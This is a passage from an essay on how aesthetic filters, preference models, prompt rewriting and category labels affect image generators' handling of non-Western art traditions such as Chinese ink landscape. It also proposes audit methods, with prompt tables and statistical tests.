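| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 483 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 548 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 1,240 | 4.1% |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 474 | 3.9% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 13 | 435 | 0.7% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 15 | 0.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 12 | 0.03% |
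| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 7 | 0.02% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All 60 Asian Art images that scored 6.5 or above were Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of them by Hokusai or Hiroshige. No Chinese painting in the museum's open collection scored that high.

How much a filter removes depends heavily on the cut-off. LAION's largest aesthetic subset, about 1.2 billion images, uses a cut-off of 4.5, which the median images in Asian Art (4.93) and Islamic Art (4.56) would both pass. A cut-off of 5.0 would remove more than half of the Asian Art but keep more than half of the European Paintings (median 5.73). Researchers often use the 6.5 subset, which has only about 625,000 images, for fine-tuning.

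### Separating culture from medium

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art above art from most of the world, but they say this may be partly because it gives higher scores to flat, figurative pictures. That could explain some of the gap between 21% and 0.1%, because one of those departments holds only paintings, while the other holds carpets, ceramics and metalwork as well as manuscript pages.

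Western objects do just as badly. Greek and Roman art, European sculpture and decorative arts, and the two medieval departments have 76,865 images between them, of which 21 (0.03%) reach a score of 6. For the Islamic, Egyptian and ancient West Asian departments, together with Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, the figure is 19 of 38,607 (0.05%). If all the regional departments are grouped as Western or non-Western, the non-Western group has the higher pass rate, at 1.8% against 1.1%, almost entirely because of Asian Art. The department figures therefore cannot show that the predictor gives art lower scores for being non-Western. Much of the difference between departments reflects the low scores it gives to photographs of pots and statues.

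The Japanese prints' high scores don't fit a simple explanation based on Western taste. Taylor and colleagues attribute them to the West's long fascination with Japanese art. This is plausible, but an explanation that counts both high and low scores as signs of Western taste is hard to refute. Hokusai and Hiroshige also used European perspective in some of their landscapes, and their prints are common online, so CLIP may have learned them unusually well.

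Within LAION's aesthetic subsets, captions that mentioned Asian or African people were more likely than those that mentioned European people to belong to images scoring 6.5 or above. The difference may come from the images themselves, or from captions that leave out a person's ethnicity when the person is white. Either way, it concerns who is in a picture, so it can't show how the filter would score a Chinese scroll.

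WikiArt gives better evidence about manner because it consists mostly of paintings. About 39% of the Realist works and 38% of the Impressionist ones scored 6 or more, compared with 9% of Cubist works and 0.3% of Abstract Expressionist ones. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762. Picasso is central to the Western canon, so the predictor is not simply reproducing that canon. It gives higher scores to pictures that resemble attractive photographs, which puts ink landscapes at a disadvantage even if culture itself has no effect.

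Comparing pictures within one medium would show what causes the low scores. The museum's images and the predictor are both public, so someone could score Chinese ink landscapes against European ink-wash landscapes, matched for size, colour and amount of blank paper. Persian and Indian manuscript paintings could be compared with European manuscript illumination in the same way. If the matched groups scored alike, the cause would be monochrome or flatness, and if the Chinese landscapes still scored lower, the cause would be something closer to tradition. Few pictures of either kind may reach 6, so the test should compare whole distributions of scores as well as pass rates. With 1,000 pictures and a true pass rate of 1%, the number of passes could easily vary from 4 to 16 by chance.

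The reason a filter removes certain works matters more for choosing a remedy than for the training data. If a filter removes ink landscapes because they are grey, the data still lacks ink landscapes.

### Aesthetic scores in generators from 2025 and 2026

Developers have continued to filter images by aesthetic score since the early versions of Stable Diffusion. They now use a variety of scorers and often raise the cut-off as training goes on. *Mage-Flow* starts with a cut-off of 4.5 on Aesthetic-V2.5 and ends with 6.5 for fine-tuning. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises its basic cut-off from 3.0 to 4.6, then adds ArtiMuse, an evaluator built on a vision-language model, and keeps images that score above 60 and eventually above 65. These scorers use different scales, so the Metropolitan pass rates can't be applied to these systems. But with a rising cut-off, a tradition could be present early in training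 and nearly absent from the last stage, when developers choose the pictures they most want the generator's output to resemble.

Some quality filters define beauty in terms of photographs. The data pipeline in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) measures how close an image is to English phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph", compares this with its closeness to a set of negative phrases, and converts the difference into a probability. A similar test for watermarks uses the phrase "a photo with text overlay". An inscribed Chinese painting could score worse on the first test because it is not a photograph, and on the second because of its writing. This is a guess based on the wording of the phrases, and scoring a few hundred inscribed paintings would test it.

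Other developers have tried to limit the damage. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes an aesthetic filter meant to preserve "stylistic diversity" across realistic, artistic and design images. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reports that 46% of an English photograph collection and 45% of a Chinese one passed its checks on lettering, prompt-following and aesthetics. This is reassuring about Chinese photographs, and the same figures for paintings, broken down by tradition, would be useful. *Intern Lumina U2* ranks all its images together by aesthetic score and keeps the top 70%. A developer could instead keep the top 70% within each tradition. This would preserve each tradition's share of the images, but the scorer would still select the ink paintings that look most like photographs.

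Strict filters can also make a generator perform worse on standard measures. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes dropping an extra filter that had kept 43% of 1.18 billion images. Among other things, the filter required that an image's longer side be no more than about three times its shorter side and that the image be neither very dark nor very bright. The generator scored 0.12 for rendering text with the filter and 0.52 without it. The experiment tested all the criteria together, so it doesn't show which ones caused the drop, but it gives developers a performance reason to loosen rules that would also exclude most handscrolls.

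### Preference models

A preference model learns from pairs of generated images in which a person has picked the better one. It gives each image a reward *r*, and the usual Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that people prefer image A to image B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then tune the generator on the rewards directly, or use them to label winning and losing pictures for it to learn from. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the popular model PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices by users of a public website, and the newer HPSv3 learned from about a million.

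The way developers select those choices can remove minority tastes before training begins. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that HPSv3's annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and that its makers kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. Almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. Filtering for agreement is a sensible way to get clean data if there is one right answer, but if painters in two traditions would choose differently, it discards the evidence of that difference.

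Guo and colleagues used the HPSv3 model to score about 10,000 real paintings. The average was 5.86, below the output of most modern generators. Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while polished AI images often get 10 to 15. Another model matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the low scores were probably not due to unrecognisable content. The results aren't broken down by culture, so they can't show whether Chinese or Persian paintings score lower than Munch's.

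Their experiments on tuning are more worrying for anyone who wants an unusual style. They asked generators for pictures with qualities that preference models penalise, such as dull light or clashing colours. One version of the Flux generator, tuned partly on an earlier HPS model, failed to move in the requested direction about 64% of the time. Guo and colleagues object that these users had explicitly asked for something else, and I think a clear request should override a default of polished pictures, even if most users like them. An ink painter who asks for pale washes and a mostly empty sheet could easily have the same problem, though the experiment didn't include ink painting.

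*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tests several preference models for gender and ethnic bias, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that many give higher scores to more attractive faces. ImageReward was the least affected, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste. If so, the bias depends on what annotators are asked as well as who they are.

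*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) comes closest to an audit by culture. Chang and Chen used 3,323 pairs of generated images showing family life, meals, religion and festivals in ten countries, and checked how often a scorer chose the image that people had judged culturally better. CLIPScore was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and PickScore 68.0%. A model they trained for this task reached 83.5%, though they had removed the pairs with close human scores and did not use the model to tune a generator. Its accuracy fell to 74.7% without a short written instruction to look for local customs and objects.

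These were pictures of drums, stews and churches, so the test covers mistakes in what a picture shows but not in its style. The same design would work for painting. Researchers could generate pairs of ink landscapes, have painters trained in the tradition choose the better one in each pair, and count how often the preference model ranks that one higher. Anyone planning to tune a generator for ink landscape should do this first, because a preference model that ranks worse paintings higher will train the generator to produce them.

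## Testing what image generators do with non-Western art

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial generators, but they can test the pictures the generators produce. In an audit, someone sends a generator a planned set of prompts, collects many pictures for each one, and asks people who know the tradition to record the errors. Anyone planning to adapt a generator should audit it first, so they can tell later whether the adaptation helped.

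Early work was much less systematic. In 2021 Ramya Srinivasan and Kanji Uchino, researchers at Fujitsu, published *Biases in Generative Art*, ten case studies of the art software of the time. Some of these programs repainted a photograph or painting in another style, and others generated pictures from labels such as "engraving". Most did not take written prompts.

In one test, Srinivasan and Uchino uploaded *Black Matriarch*, a 1970 painting by the Black folk artist Clementine Hunter, to an app called GoART. The app's Expressionism filter tinted the woman's face red, and its Byzantine filter tinted it blue. A white Renaissance sculpture of a youth changed colour much less under the Expressionism filter. The researchers see this as racial bias. Expressionist painters did give people red and green faces, so the red alone could be imitation. The claim of bias therefore depends on the app treating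 dark and light faces differently, which two pictures can't establish, especially when one is a painting and the other a sculpture. The app may tint every dark area, which would still be unfair to dark-skinned sitters but would need a different fix. Fifty portraits in one medium, with a range of skin tones, would have been a better test.

Ukiyo-e was the only non-Western art Srinivasan and Uchino could study, because so little software covered any other. One model's developers took its yellowish pictures as proof that it had learned the style, and the evidence offered for a second model also seemed to be colour. Srinivasan and Uchino objected that the pictures lacked the exaggerated foreshortening, asymmetrical design, flat unshaded colour and boldly cropped figures of real ukiyo-e. Much of the yellow in old prints probably comes from aged paper, so the models may have learned the condition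 of the prints better than their design.

The same model's makers said that it had captured the dull colours of the French artist Gustave Doré. They had trained it mostly on his engravings, which are grey, though Doré also painted in colour. To isolate an artist's effect on a picture, one has to compare works of the same genre *g*, movement *a* and material *m*, and then average over all of these:

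P(picture | do(artist)) = Σ P(picture | artist, g, a, m) P(g, a, m)

Here "do(artist)" means choosing the artist while keeping everything else the same. In an audit, that means comparing works of the same genre and medium, such as ink landscapes with other ink landscapes. Srinivasan and Uchino concede that the formula fails if something unrecorded, such as the artist's emotions, also matters.

### Choosing the prompts

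Testing an image generator takes more than one prompt per subject. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked for a picture of banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, in *CuRe*, a test of how generators depict things from 64 countries. The name alone produced a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produced a man. When the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling, food appeared, but a Ghanaian rater said it looked like a generic dumpling. Comparing the images shows what the generator already associates with the name and what the prompt has to supply.

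The same method works for a painting tradition. The prompts below all have the same subject, so differences between the pictures should come from the added words.

| Wording | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A painting of mountains, a river and a traveller | Which tradition the generator uses by default |
| Country | A Chinese painting of mountains, a river and a traveller | What the name of the country adds |
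| Tradition, in English | A Chinese ink landscape with mountains, a river and a traveller | What the English name of the tradition adds |
| Tradition, in its own language | 一幅水墨山水画,画有群山、河流和一位旅人 | Whether the language matters |
| Form only | A brush-and-ink painting of mountains, a river and a traveller, with several viewpoints, no vanishing point and much blank paper | Whether the generator can organise the picture this way when told to |
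| Western control | A French Impressionist painting of mountains, a river and a traveller | How often the generator gets a Western tradition wrong |

A native speaker should check the translation, as Urman and colleagues arranged for the 14 non-English languages in their study. The test also needs a Western control, which is easy to forget. If specialists in Impressionism find as many errors as specialists in ink painting do, the generator is bad at painting in general, and the case for cultural bias is weak.

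Naming a thing and describing it can give very different results. Zweig (2025), in *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, got recognisable pictures from the generator DALL-E 2 by asking for "the crucifixion", but when he asked for a "man nailed to the cross", he got men who looked like stock-photo models holding crosses with nails in them. These are one art historian's experiments with an old system, and newer generators follow descriptions much better. The results are still a good reason to test the name of a tradition separately from a description of its form.

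Refusals also belong in the results, because an auditor who drops the refused prompts will overestimate how much of a tradition the generator covers. The website NightCafe rejected Zweig's request for the "Massacre of the Innocents", a common subject in European religious painting. In *CuRe*, DALL-E 3 returned 78.5% of the requested art pictures, compared with 97.6% for food and 33.5% for famous people. The art prompts included busts and statues, so the system may have been refusing to depict named individuals. Indian temple sculpture seems an obvious place to check for refusals because it includes many nude figures.

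#### Default styles

Neutral prompts reveal which style a generator chooses when nobody names one. The best model for this part of an audit is a study of historical periods. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, wrote prompts of the form "a person [activity] in the [time period]", with 100 activities and ten periods. They collected ten pictures per prompt from each of three open generators, 30,000 in all. A classifier then sorted the pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, and colour or monochrome photographs. For each generator and period, the dominance score is the share of the most common style *s*:

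D = max P(s)

When the prompts mentioned no style, the generators had strong defaults. For the seventeenth century, 93% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL were engravings, while 86% of those from Stable Diffusion 3 and 88% of those from FLUX.1 Schnell were paintings. Asking Stable Diffusion XL for photorealism lowered the share of engravings only to 83%.

An auditor of painting traditions can calculate the same score by having specialists name the tradition that each neutral picture most resembles. The classifier isn't suitable for this, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained it on WikiArt and its "painting" class doesn't separate ink from oil. Their results also suggest caution about dates in prompts. In "a seventeenth-century Persian picture", the words "seventeenth-century" alone might make the output look like a European engraving, so an audit should test each prompt with and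 without the date.

### Repeats, reference works and coders

Generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If an error occurs in a fraction *p* of pictures, the chance that *n* pictures all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects one picture in five, there is a 41% chance that a sample of four pictures won't show it, and an 11% chance with ten. Ten pictures for each of the six wordings above, on each of ten subjects, makes 600 per generator, which would take each specialist ten hours at a minute per picture. Each wording then has 100 pictures, and an error rate of 30% has a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so with a fixed budget, adding subjects usually helps more than adding repeats.

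The specialists also need about forty genuine works to compare with the generated pictures. These should come from different periods and schools, and include living artists and hard-to-classify cases such as Castiglione, who brought European perspective to the Chinese court. Some lesser-known genuine works should be mixed in with the generated pictures, unlabelled and at the same size. If the specialists find "Western perspective" in 10% of the genuine paintings, a rate of 15% in the generated ones is only weak evidence of bias.

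*CuRe* shows what can happen when raters aren't specialists. Rege and colleagues recruited three people from the relevant country through a survey website and paid them to rate each picture. Two of them disagreed about a picture meant to show a sixteenth-century Italian fresco, the *Stanza dell'Amore Coniugale*. One gave it 1 out of 5 because the clothes, composition and colours did not look like Italian art of that century. The other gave it 4 and mentioned only one fault, that the lovers touch and almost kiss, which they don't do in the fresco. The first rater judged mainly the style and the second commented only on what the figures were doing, so an average of their scores doesn't reflect either judgment.

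In another case, the prompt was *Zwölf Glaubensartikel* (German for "twelve articles of faith"), and the generator produced a forest. The raters, who didn't know the work, were asked how likely they were to find the thing in the picture in their country. The forest could have been there, so they were right to give it a high score, on average 4.7 out of 5, but the question wasn't about art.

Specialists should therefore record separate errors instead of giving one overall score. At least two should code every picture independently, without knowing which generator or wording produced it. They can judge line and space without the prompt, and then read the subject and date requested to judge content. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

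α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, two experts scored 0.76 to 0.97 when they coded features such as flags and modern buildings. Agreement about brushwork will probably be lower. When two painters disagree about whether the space in a picture works, the auditor should report the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

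### The errors to record

This list gives coders five errors to look for, described for Chinese ink landscape. Other traditions need different details.

| Error | What it looks like in an ink landscape |
|---|---|
| Western space or shading | A single vanishing point, cast shadows, or rocks modelled by light from one side |
| Motifs without structure | Mist, pines and a red seal, arranged as in a photograph |
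| Mixed traditions | Outlines from Japanese prints or Korean dress in a picture meant to be Chinese |
| False inscriptions | Invented characters, meaningless text or the signature of a real painter |
| Exotic or antique setting | Robes and pagodas in a picture meant to show the present day |

The evidence that image generators apply Western conventions of space and shading to non-Western art is anecdotal. The ukiyo-e pictures that Srinivasan and Uchino criticised lacked flat colour and foreshortening. One of the two models that made them repaints photographs and largely keeps their layout, so the results have the camera's perspective. This doesn't explain spatial errors in current generators, which build the layout from noise, so researchers need to count those errors separately.

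Programs also copy motifs and colours without structure when they imitate Western art. Srinivasan and Uchino used the website DeepArt to redo a portrait by the American painter Mary Cassatt in the style of the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. The colours changed, but the face kept its natural proportions, whereas Kirchner distorted faces to express emotion. A Cubist painting of propellers, redone in the style of a Futurist battle scene, had none of the movement that Futurists cared about. These are single examples from old software, but they suggest that a program can learn a style's colours more easily than its way of organising a picture, whatever the culture.

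The documented examples of mixed traditions are buildings. One Chinese rater in *CuRe* said that the main tower in a picture of Shanghai's Yangpu Bridge looked European, while another gave the same picture full marks as a typical modern Chinese bridge. An Iranian rater said that the floor pattern in a picture of Tehran's Golestan Palace does not occur in Iranian architecture. These are individual remarks, and the disagreement about the bridge shows how easily one person can see foreign influence where another sees none. A coder judging paintings also has to allow for real mixtures, such as Mughal miniatures that borrowed from European prints.

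None of the audits described here counted false inscriptions, although these should be the easiest error to count, since anyone who reads classical Chinese can tell whether an inscription makes sense. Generators have become much better at writing text, so an auditor may find fewer nonsense characters and more legible inscriptions that are wrong, such as a famous painter's signature on a picture that painter never made. A seal from a later century than the painting is not necessarily an error, because collectors often stamped their seals on old paintings.

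Researchers have measured the use of exotic and antique settings far better than the other four errors, though in images of everyday scenes rather than paintings. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* rated images of festivals in Western countries 3.45 on a five-point scale of modernity and those of festivals elsewhere 2.25. Pictures of women from non-Western countries averaged 3.90 traditional cultural symbols, compared with 2.52 for men from the same countries and about 2.4 for Western women and men. City scenes showed almost no difference between Western and non-Western countries, so an audit that used only these scenes would have missed the problem.

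This error is hard to judge in paintings. Robes are normal in an ink landscape if the prompt gives no date, so marking them as an error would penalize the generator for following the tradition. But living ink painters also paint motorways and apartment blocks. A better test is to ask for an ink painting of a motorway and count how often the generator produces a mountain path instead.

### Do non-Western subjects come out worse?

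The answer in *CuRe* is "slightly, on average". Its 300 items are divided equally between food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people, with 123 from richer countries (the "Global North") and 177 from poorer ones. Raters answered 2,700 surveys about pictures from three open generators. On a scale from 1 to 5, they judged how likely they were to find the thing shown in their own country:

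| Generator | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2.94 | 2.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.02 | 2.96 |

These differences are small, and the scores are mediocre everywhere. With FLUX.1, North America scored highest at 3.29, but Europe's 2.77 was slightly below Africa's 2.83 and Asia's 2.84. When Rege and colleagues averaged the ratings by country, India came first at 3.91, ahead of the United States at 3.46, and Sweden got 2.09. Some countries had only a few items, so their exact ranks are unreliable. Still, a simple division between the West and everyone else fits these scores badly.

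General improvements in image quality don't seem to help much either. In public votes between pairs of pictures, people would prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time, but the newer model's rating for cultural representativeness was 2.99, compared with 2.72 for the older one. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so current generators may score higher. The weak link between popularity and cultural accuracy is the more useful finding, because it means an auditor can't assume a new and popular generator has fixed the problem.

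*CuRe* is less informative about art than its size suggests. Its 50 art items are busts, frescoes, oil paintings, pottery and statues. Rege and colleagues built the list from Wikimedia categories sorted by country, and it has no category for ink painting, miniatures or woodblock prints, so it could include an Indian oil painting but not a Chinese scroll. The pottery examples do show that image generators can fail on both Western and non-Western art. DALL-E 3 drew Indian clay lamps correctly every time, but its images of the jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, did not look like pottery, and it missed the specific details of an ancient Greek amphora.

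*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* also challenges the division. It used GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and Nano Banana to generate images of 11 subjects, such as "women" and "festivals", for each of 12 countries. Four vision-language models coded the images, and experts checked 67 of them. Each country's index was its score for political symbols minus its score for exotic cultural symbols. Only the United States (+0.17) and Britain (+0.02) scored above zero. France (−0.44) and Germany (−0.49) were close to Russia (−0.45) and South Korea (−0.48). The study concludes that "English-language centrism" describes the generators better than a bias of West against East.

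The results for France and Germany are good evidence against the simpler explanation, but the alternative was proposed after the results were known and depends on two countries. Australia, which is also English-speaking, scored −0.24. All the prompts were in English, so the study couldn't test whether language was the cause.

The index also depends heavily on flags. A prominent flag raises the political score and the lack of one raises the exotic score, so flags count twice. Americans display their flag more than Germans do, so the lack of a flag doesn't make a picture of a German street exotic. The design has only 36 festival pictures, but the test for festivals has 144 data points, apparently because it counted each picture once for each of the four models that coded it. Counting the same picture four times makes a result look more certain than it is, because the four codings aren't independent.

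An audit of painting could sensibly include several Western controls, such as Russian icons, Norwegian rose painting and American Regionalism, along with French Impressionism. If image generators render the icons as badly as the ink landscapes, the shortage of material in English may matter more than whether a tradition is Western.

### Separating the causes

Auditors can't tell what to fix just by counting errors. A generator might put a vanishing point in an ink landscape because its training data included too few such landscapes, because it can't process the prompt's language properly, because a language model rewrote the prompt, or because later tuning made its output more like popular pictures. These causes can act together, so auditors have to change one thing at a time.

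| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Original and rewritten prompts on a generator that does no rewriting | More errors with the rewritten prompts |
| Language | The same prompt in two languages on such a generator | More errors in one language |
| Tuning | The same generator before and after preference tuning | More errors after tuning |
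| Scarce data or poor captions | Traditions with many and few captioned works in an open training set; name of the tradition against a description of its form | More errors where captioned works are scarcer, or fewer errors with the description |

#### Rewriting and language

Prompt rewriting has the clearest experimental evidence, which comes from Urman and colleagues. They adapted 280 everyday scenes to 31 pairs of language and place, and tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten prompt as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the rewritten prompts with and without the place. The United States scored between 0.21 and 0.31, and Finland reached 0.47.

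A large change can be perfectly appropriate, so they also measured what they call flattening, as the average of two shares:

F = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of one place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of that place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic settings had the worst scores because words such as "snow" and "chalet" turned up in prompts on almost every topic.

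In their experiment with two open generators, the researchers used a vision-language model to describe the pictures and calculated flattening from the descriptions. GPT-Image's rewriting raised flattening from 0.75 to 0.86 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2. The rewriting added kangaroos and the outback to pictures of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones to pictures of Britain. India was a partial exception, because the generators added bindis and dhotis even without rewriting, while rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. So the rewriting and the image model each cause some of the stereotyping. In the commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the visual terms distinctive of a place were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

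All of this concerns everyday scenes, and a rewriter might even help an ink landscape by adding accurate terms. An auditor can find out with the same paired design. Suppose that 100 different subjects each yield one picture from the original prompt and one from the rewritten prompt. Pairs in which both pictures or neither have an error say nothing about the difference. If *b* pairs have an error only in the rewritten version and *c* only in the original, McNemar's test calculates

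χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With *b* = 24 and *c* = 10, this is about 5.8. Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the rewriting probably made things worse.

The effect of prompt language is hard to test on commercial systems that rewrite prompts. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, regardless of the user's language. Comparing Chinese and English prompts on those systems therefore mostly tests the rewriter's translation, and the image model may never receive the Chinese text. GPT-Image-1.5 returned about 53% of its rewritten prompts in other languages. A clean test needs an open generator that can process Chinese prompts. In an extra experiment on Switzerland, Urman and colleagues compared translated, English and rewritten prompts, and found that rewriting had an effect beyond that of language.

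#### Scarce data and tuning

Scarce training data is the most popular explanation, and *CuRe* tests it directly. The captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 are public, so Rege and colleagues counted how often each item's name appeared in them and compared the counts with raters' judgments of how likely the picture was to show the named item. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. For food it was 0.59, so generators draw well-documented dishes better. For art it was 0.04, and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 across the three generators.

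This doesn't rule out scarce data as a cause. The names of many art items hardly ever appear in the captions, and if almost all the names are rare, differences in rarity can't predict much. The names were also those of individual works, and a generator could paint a convincing ink landscape without having seen a particular scroll if it had seen many others with informative captions. A better test would count captions for whole traditions and compare those counts with specialists' error rates.

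The form-only wording in the first table helps show why a generator fails. If the generator gets the space right when the prompt describes the layout, but wrong when the prompt is "Chinese ink landscape", it can produce the structure but hasn't learned to link it to the name. Training on more pictures with the same vague captions would then help little. If both wordings fail, the generator may have been trained on too few such pictures, or it may be unable to process the description correctly. Prompting it with a description of a familiar layout, such as a road running to a vanishing point, would test the second possibility.

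Testing the effect of preference tuning requires comparing versions of one generator from before and after tuning, but only some developers release the earlier version. Guo and colleagues' experiments give good reason to suspect tuning, because a tuned version of Flux often ignored requests for unfashionable qualities. If both versions are available, the auditor can use the same prompts, random starting noise and coders for each, and apply McNemar's test again.

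Closed systems allow fewer of these comparisons, and companies can withdraw access. Urman and colleagues planned to include the image generator of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but had to leave it out when xAI stopped showing its rewritten prompts.

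## Building subject and style categories that fit a tradition

If an audit finds that a generator correctly produces an ink landscape from a description of its form but not from the tradition's name, the fault probably lies in the labels and captions. Whoever adapts the model then has to choose better ones. The two best-known museum classifications, Iconclass and the Getty's Art & Architecture Thesaurus, are obvious places to look, but both started from Western art.

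### How a label becomes a training signal

*Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) describes a generator that takes labels instead of a written prompt. Its developers trained it on about 80,000 works from WikiArt, each with labels such as genre, style and painter. In this kind of model, one network makes pictures from labels and random noise, and a second network learns to tell them from real works. Training adjusts the first network until its pictures for a given label resemble the real works with that label.

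The label therefore determines which works the model treats as alike. If a label *c* covers several traditions *t*, a generator that has learned it perfectly produces a mixture:

P(picture | c) = Σ P(t | c) P(picture | t, c)

Suppose the label "Asian painting" covers 900 Japanese prints and 100 Chinese ink landscapes. A generator that matched these proportions would produce prints nine times out of ten for that label, and a real one might also blend the two styles. Doubling the number of landscapes would raise their share to only about 18%, while giving the existing 100 their own label would separate them without requiring any new images. In a generator that takes text prompts, captions have the same effect as labels.

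Very narrow labels cause a different problem, because a model learns little from a handful of examples. The StyleGAN developers replaced every label that appeared fewer than 100 times with UNKNOWN, which they also used for missing information. This is a reasonable response, but it groups a rare school of painting with every other rare school and with unlabelled works.

A hierarchy is a better fallback because a school with only 60 works can take the label of the wider tradition. *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations* (2026) describes an earlier system that uses the Iconclass hierarchy similarly. Its developers trained CLIP on synthetic image-text pairs made from Iconclass keywords, then built the links between broader and narrower subjects into a classifier, which substantially improved its accuracy, particularly on rare subjects. A tradition benefits from this only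 if the broader category is sensible.

### Categories from outside the tradition

*ArtELingo* (Mohamed, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022) lists ten genres in WikiArt: portrait, landscape, genre painting (scenes of everyday life), religious painting, abstract painting, cityscape, sketch and study, still life, nude, and illustration. Chinese flower-and-bird painting doesn't fit any of them. A cataloguer might label a painting of a magpie on a plum branch a still life, although the bird is alive, or a sketch, because it is in ink on paper. Calling it a still life groups it with Dutch paintings of fruit on tables, while calling it a sketch groups a finished work with preparatory drawings.

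Chinese painting has a landscape genre too, so the label "landscape" is accurate about the subject. But it groups ink paintings of mountains with oil paintings of fields, and most of the paintings in that group use linear perspective. None of WikiArt's 27 style labels is Chinese, so they don't help.

The division between fine art and craft can separate works that belong together. A dataset limited to paintings could include a page from a Persian manuscript but leave out a carpet with similar ornament from the same court. A model trained on it would have far fewer examples of that ornament to learn from than the court's artists had.

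Painter labels work badly for traditions in which workshops or unnamed artists made most of the art. Under the StyleGAN developers' rule, an unsigned Mughal miniature and an unsigned Ethiopian icon would both be labelled with the painter UNKNOWN. A field for the workshop, court or place would give the model more information. Named artists can also be mislabelled. Hokusai used the names Shunrō and Sōri at different stages of his career, so a program that matches names exactly would count him as three painters.

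Museum departments are an even less suitable source of labels. The Metropolitan Museum has one department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, so using its name as a label would group a Benin bronze with a Maya vessel and a Māori carving, which share no technique or history. Bignotti (2025), in *Potential bias in AI*, argues that Western scholarship long set African art apart as a separate and inferior category, and that language models trained on such writing can repeat this view. The paper is theoretical and concerns text, so it isn't evidence about image generators. Still, a developer can easily leave department names out of the captions and use the culture and place fields where the museum has filled them in.

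### Iconclass

Iconclass is a system for classifying what pictures show. Henri van de Waal, an art historian at Leiden, devised it around 1950. Sherman (1987), in *ICONCLASS*, describes its aim as classifying "all representable subjects in Western art". Museums and libraries around the world now use it, according to Folger's *Iconclass*. Several art datasets also take their labels from it, as *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) notes, so its gaps can end up in models.

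Every subject has a code, and each added character makes the subject narrower. Posthumus (2020), in *ICONCLASS*, gives the example of a heart:

| Code | Subject |
|---|---|
| 3 | Human being |
| 31 | Man in a general biological sense |
| 31A | The (nude) human figure |
| 31A2 | Anatomy |
| 31A22 | Parts of the human body |
| 31A222 | Chest |
| 31A2221 | Heart |

A search for 31A22 can therefore return every picture of a body part, including those that a cataloguer coded only as hearts. *Multimodal Search on Iconclass using Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models* (Santini, Tan and colleagues, 2023) added a CLIP-based search engine that finds suitable Iconclass subjects from a picture or a phrase.

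The Western origin shows most clearly at the top of the hierarchy. One of the ten main divisions covers the Bible and another covers classical mythology and ancient history, but stories from the Buddha's lives or the *Ramayana* have no division of their own. Within "Religion and Magic", Christianity has its own heading, while Buddhism, Hinduism and Islam come under "non-Christian religions". If a developer replaced rare labels with broader ones, a Buddhist paradise and a Hindu god could get the same label.

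Iconclass does much better with ordinary subjects. Mountains, horses and people crossing bridges occur in the art of many cultures, so an ink landscape is fairly easy to index at this level. Cataloguers can also propose additions in a section of the Iconclass forum called "Missing concepts", where they post pictures for which they couldn't find a term. This can fill gaps one at a time, but it doesn't change the ten divisions.

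### The Getty vocabularies

The Art & Architecture Thesaurus, or AAT, covers kinds of objects, materials, techniques, styles and roles. Each record describes one concept and has a number, a preferred term, synonyms in several languages, a definition and links to related concepts. "Steel engravings", for instance, comes under "engravings", which comes under "intaglio prints", which comes under "prints". A concept can come under more than one broader concept, so a cataloguer doesn't always have to choose between two ways of classifying it.

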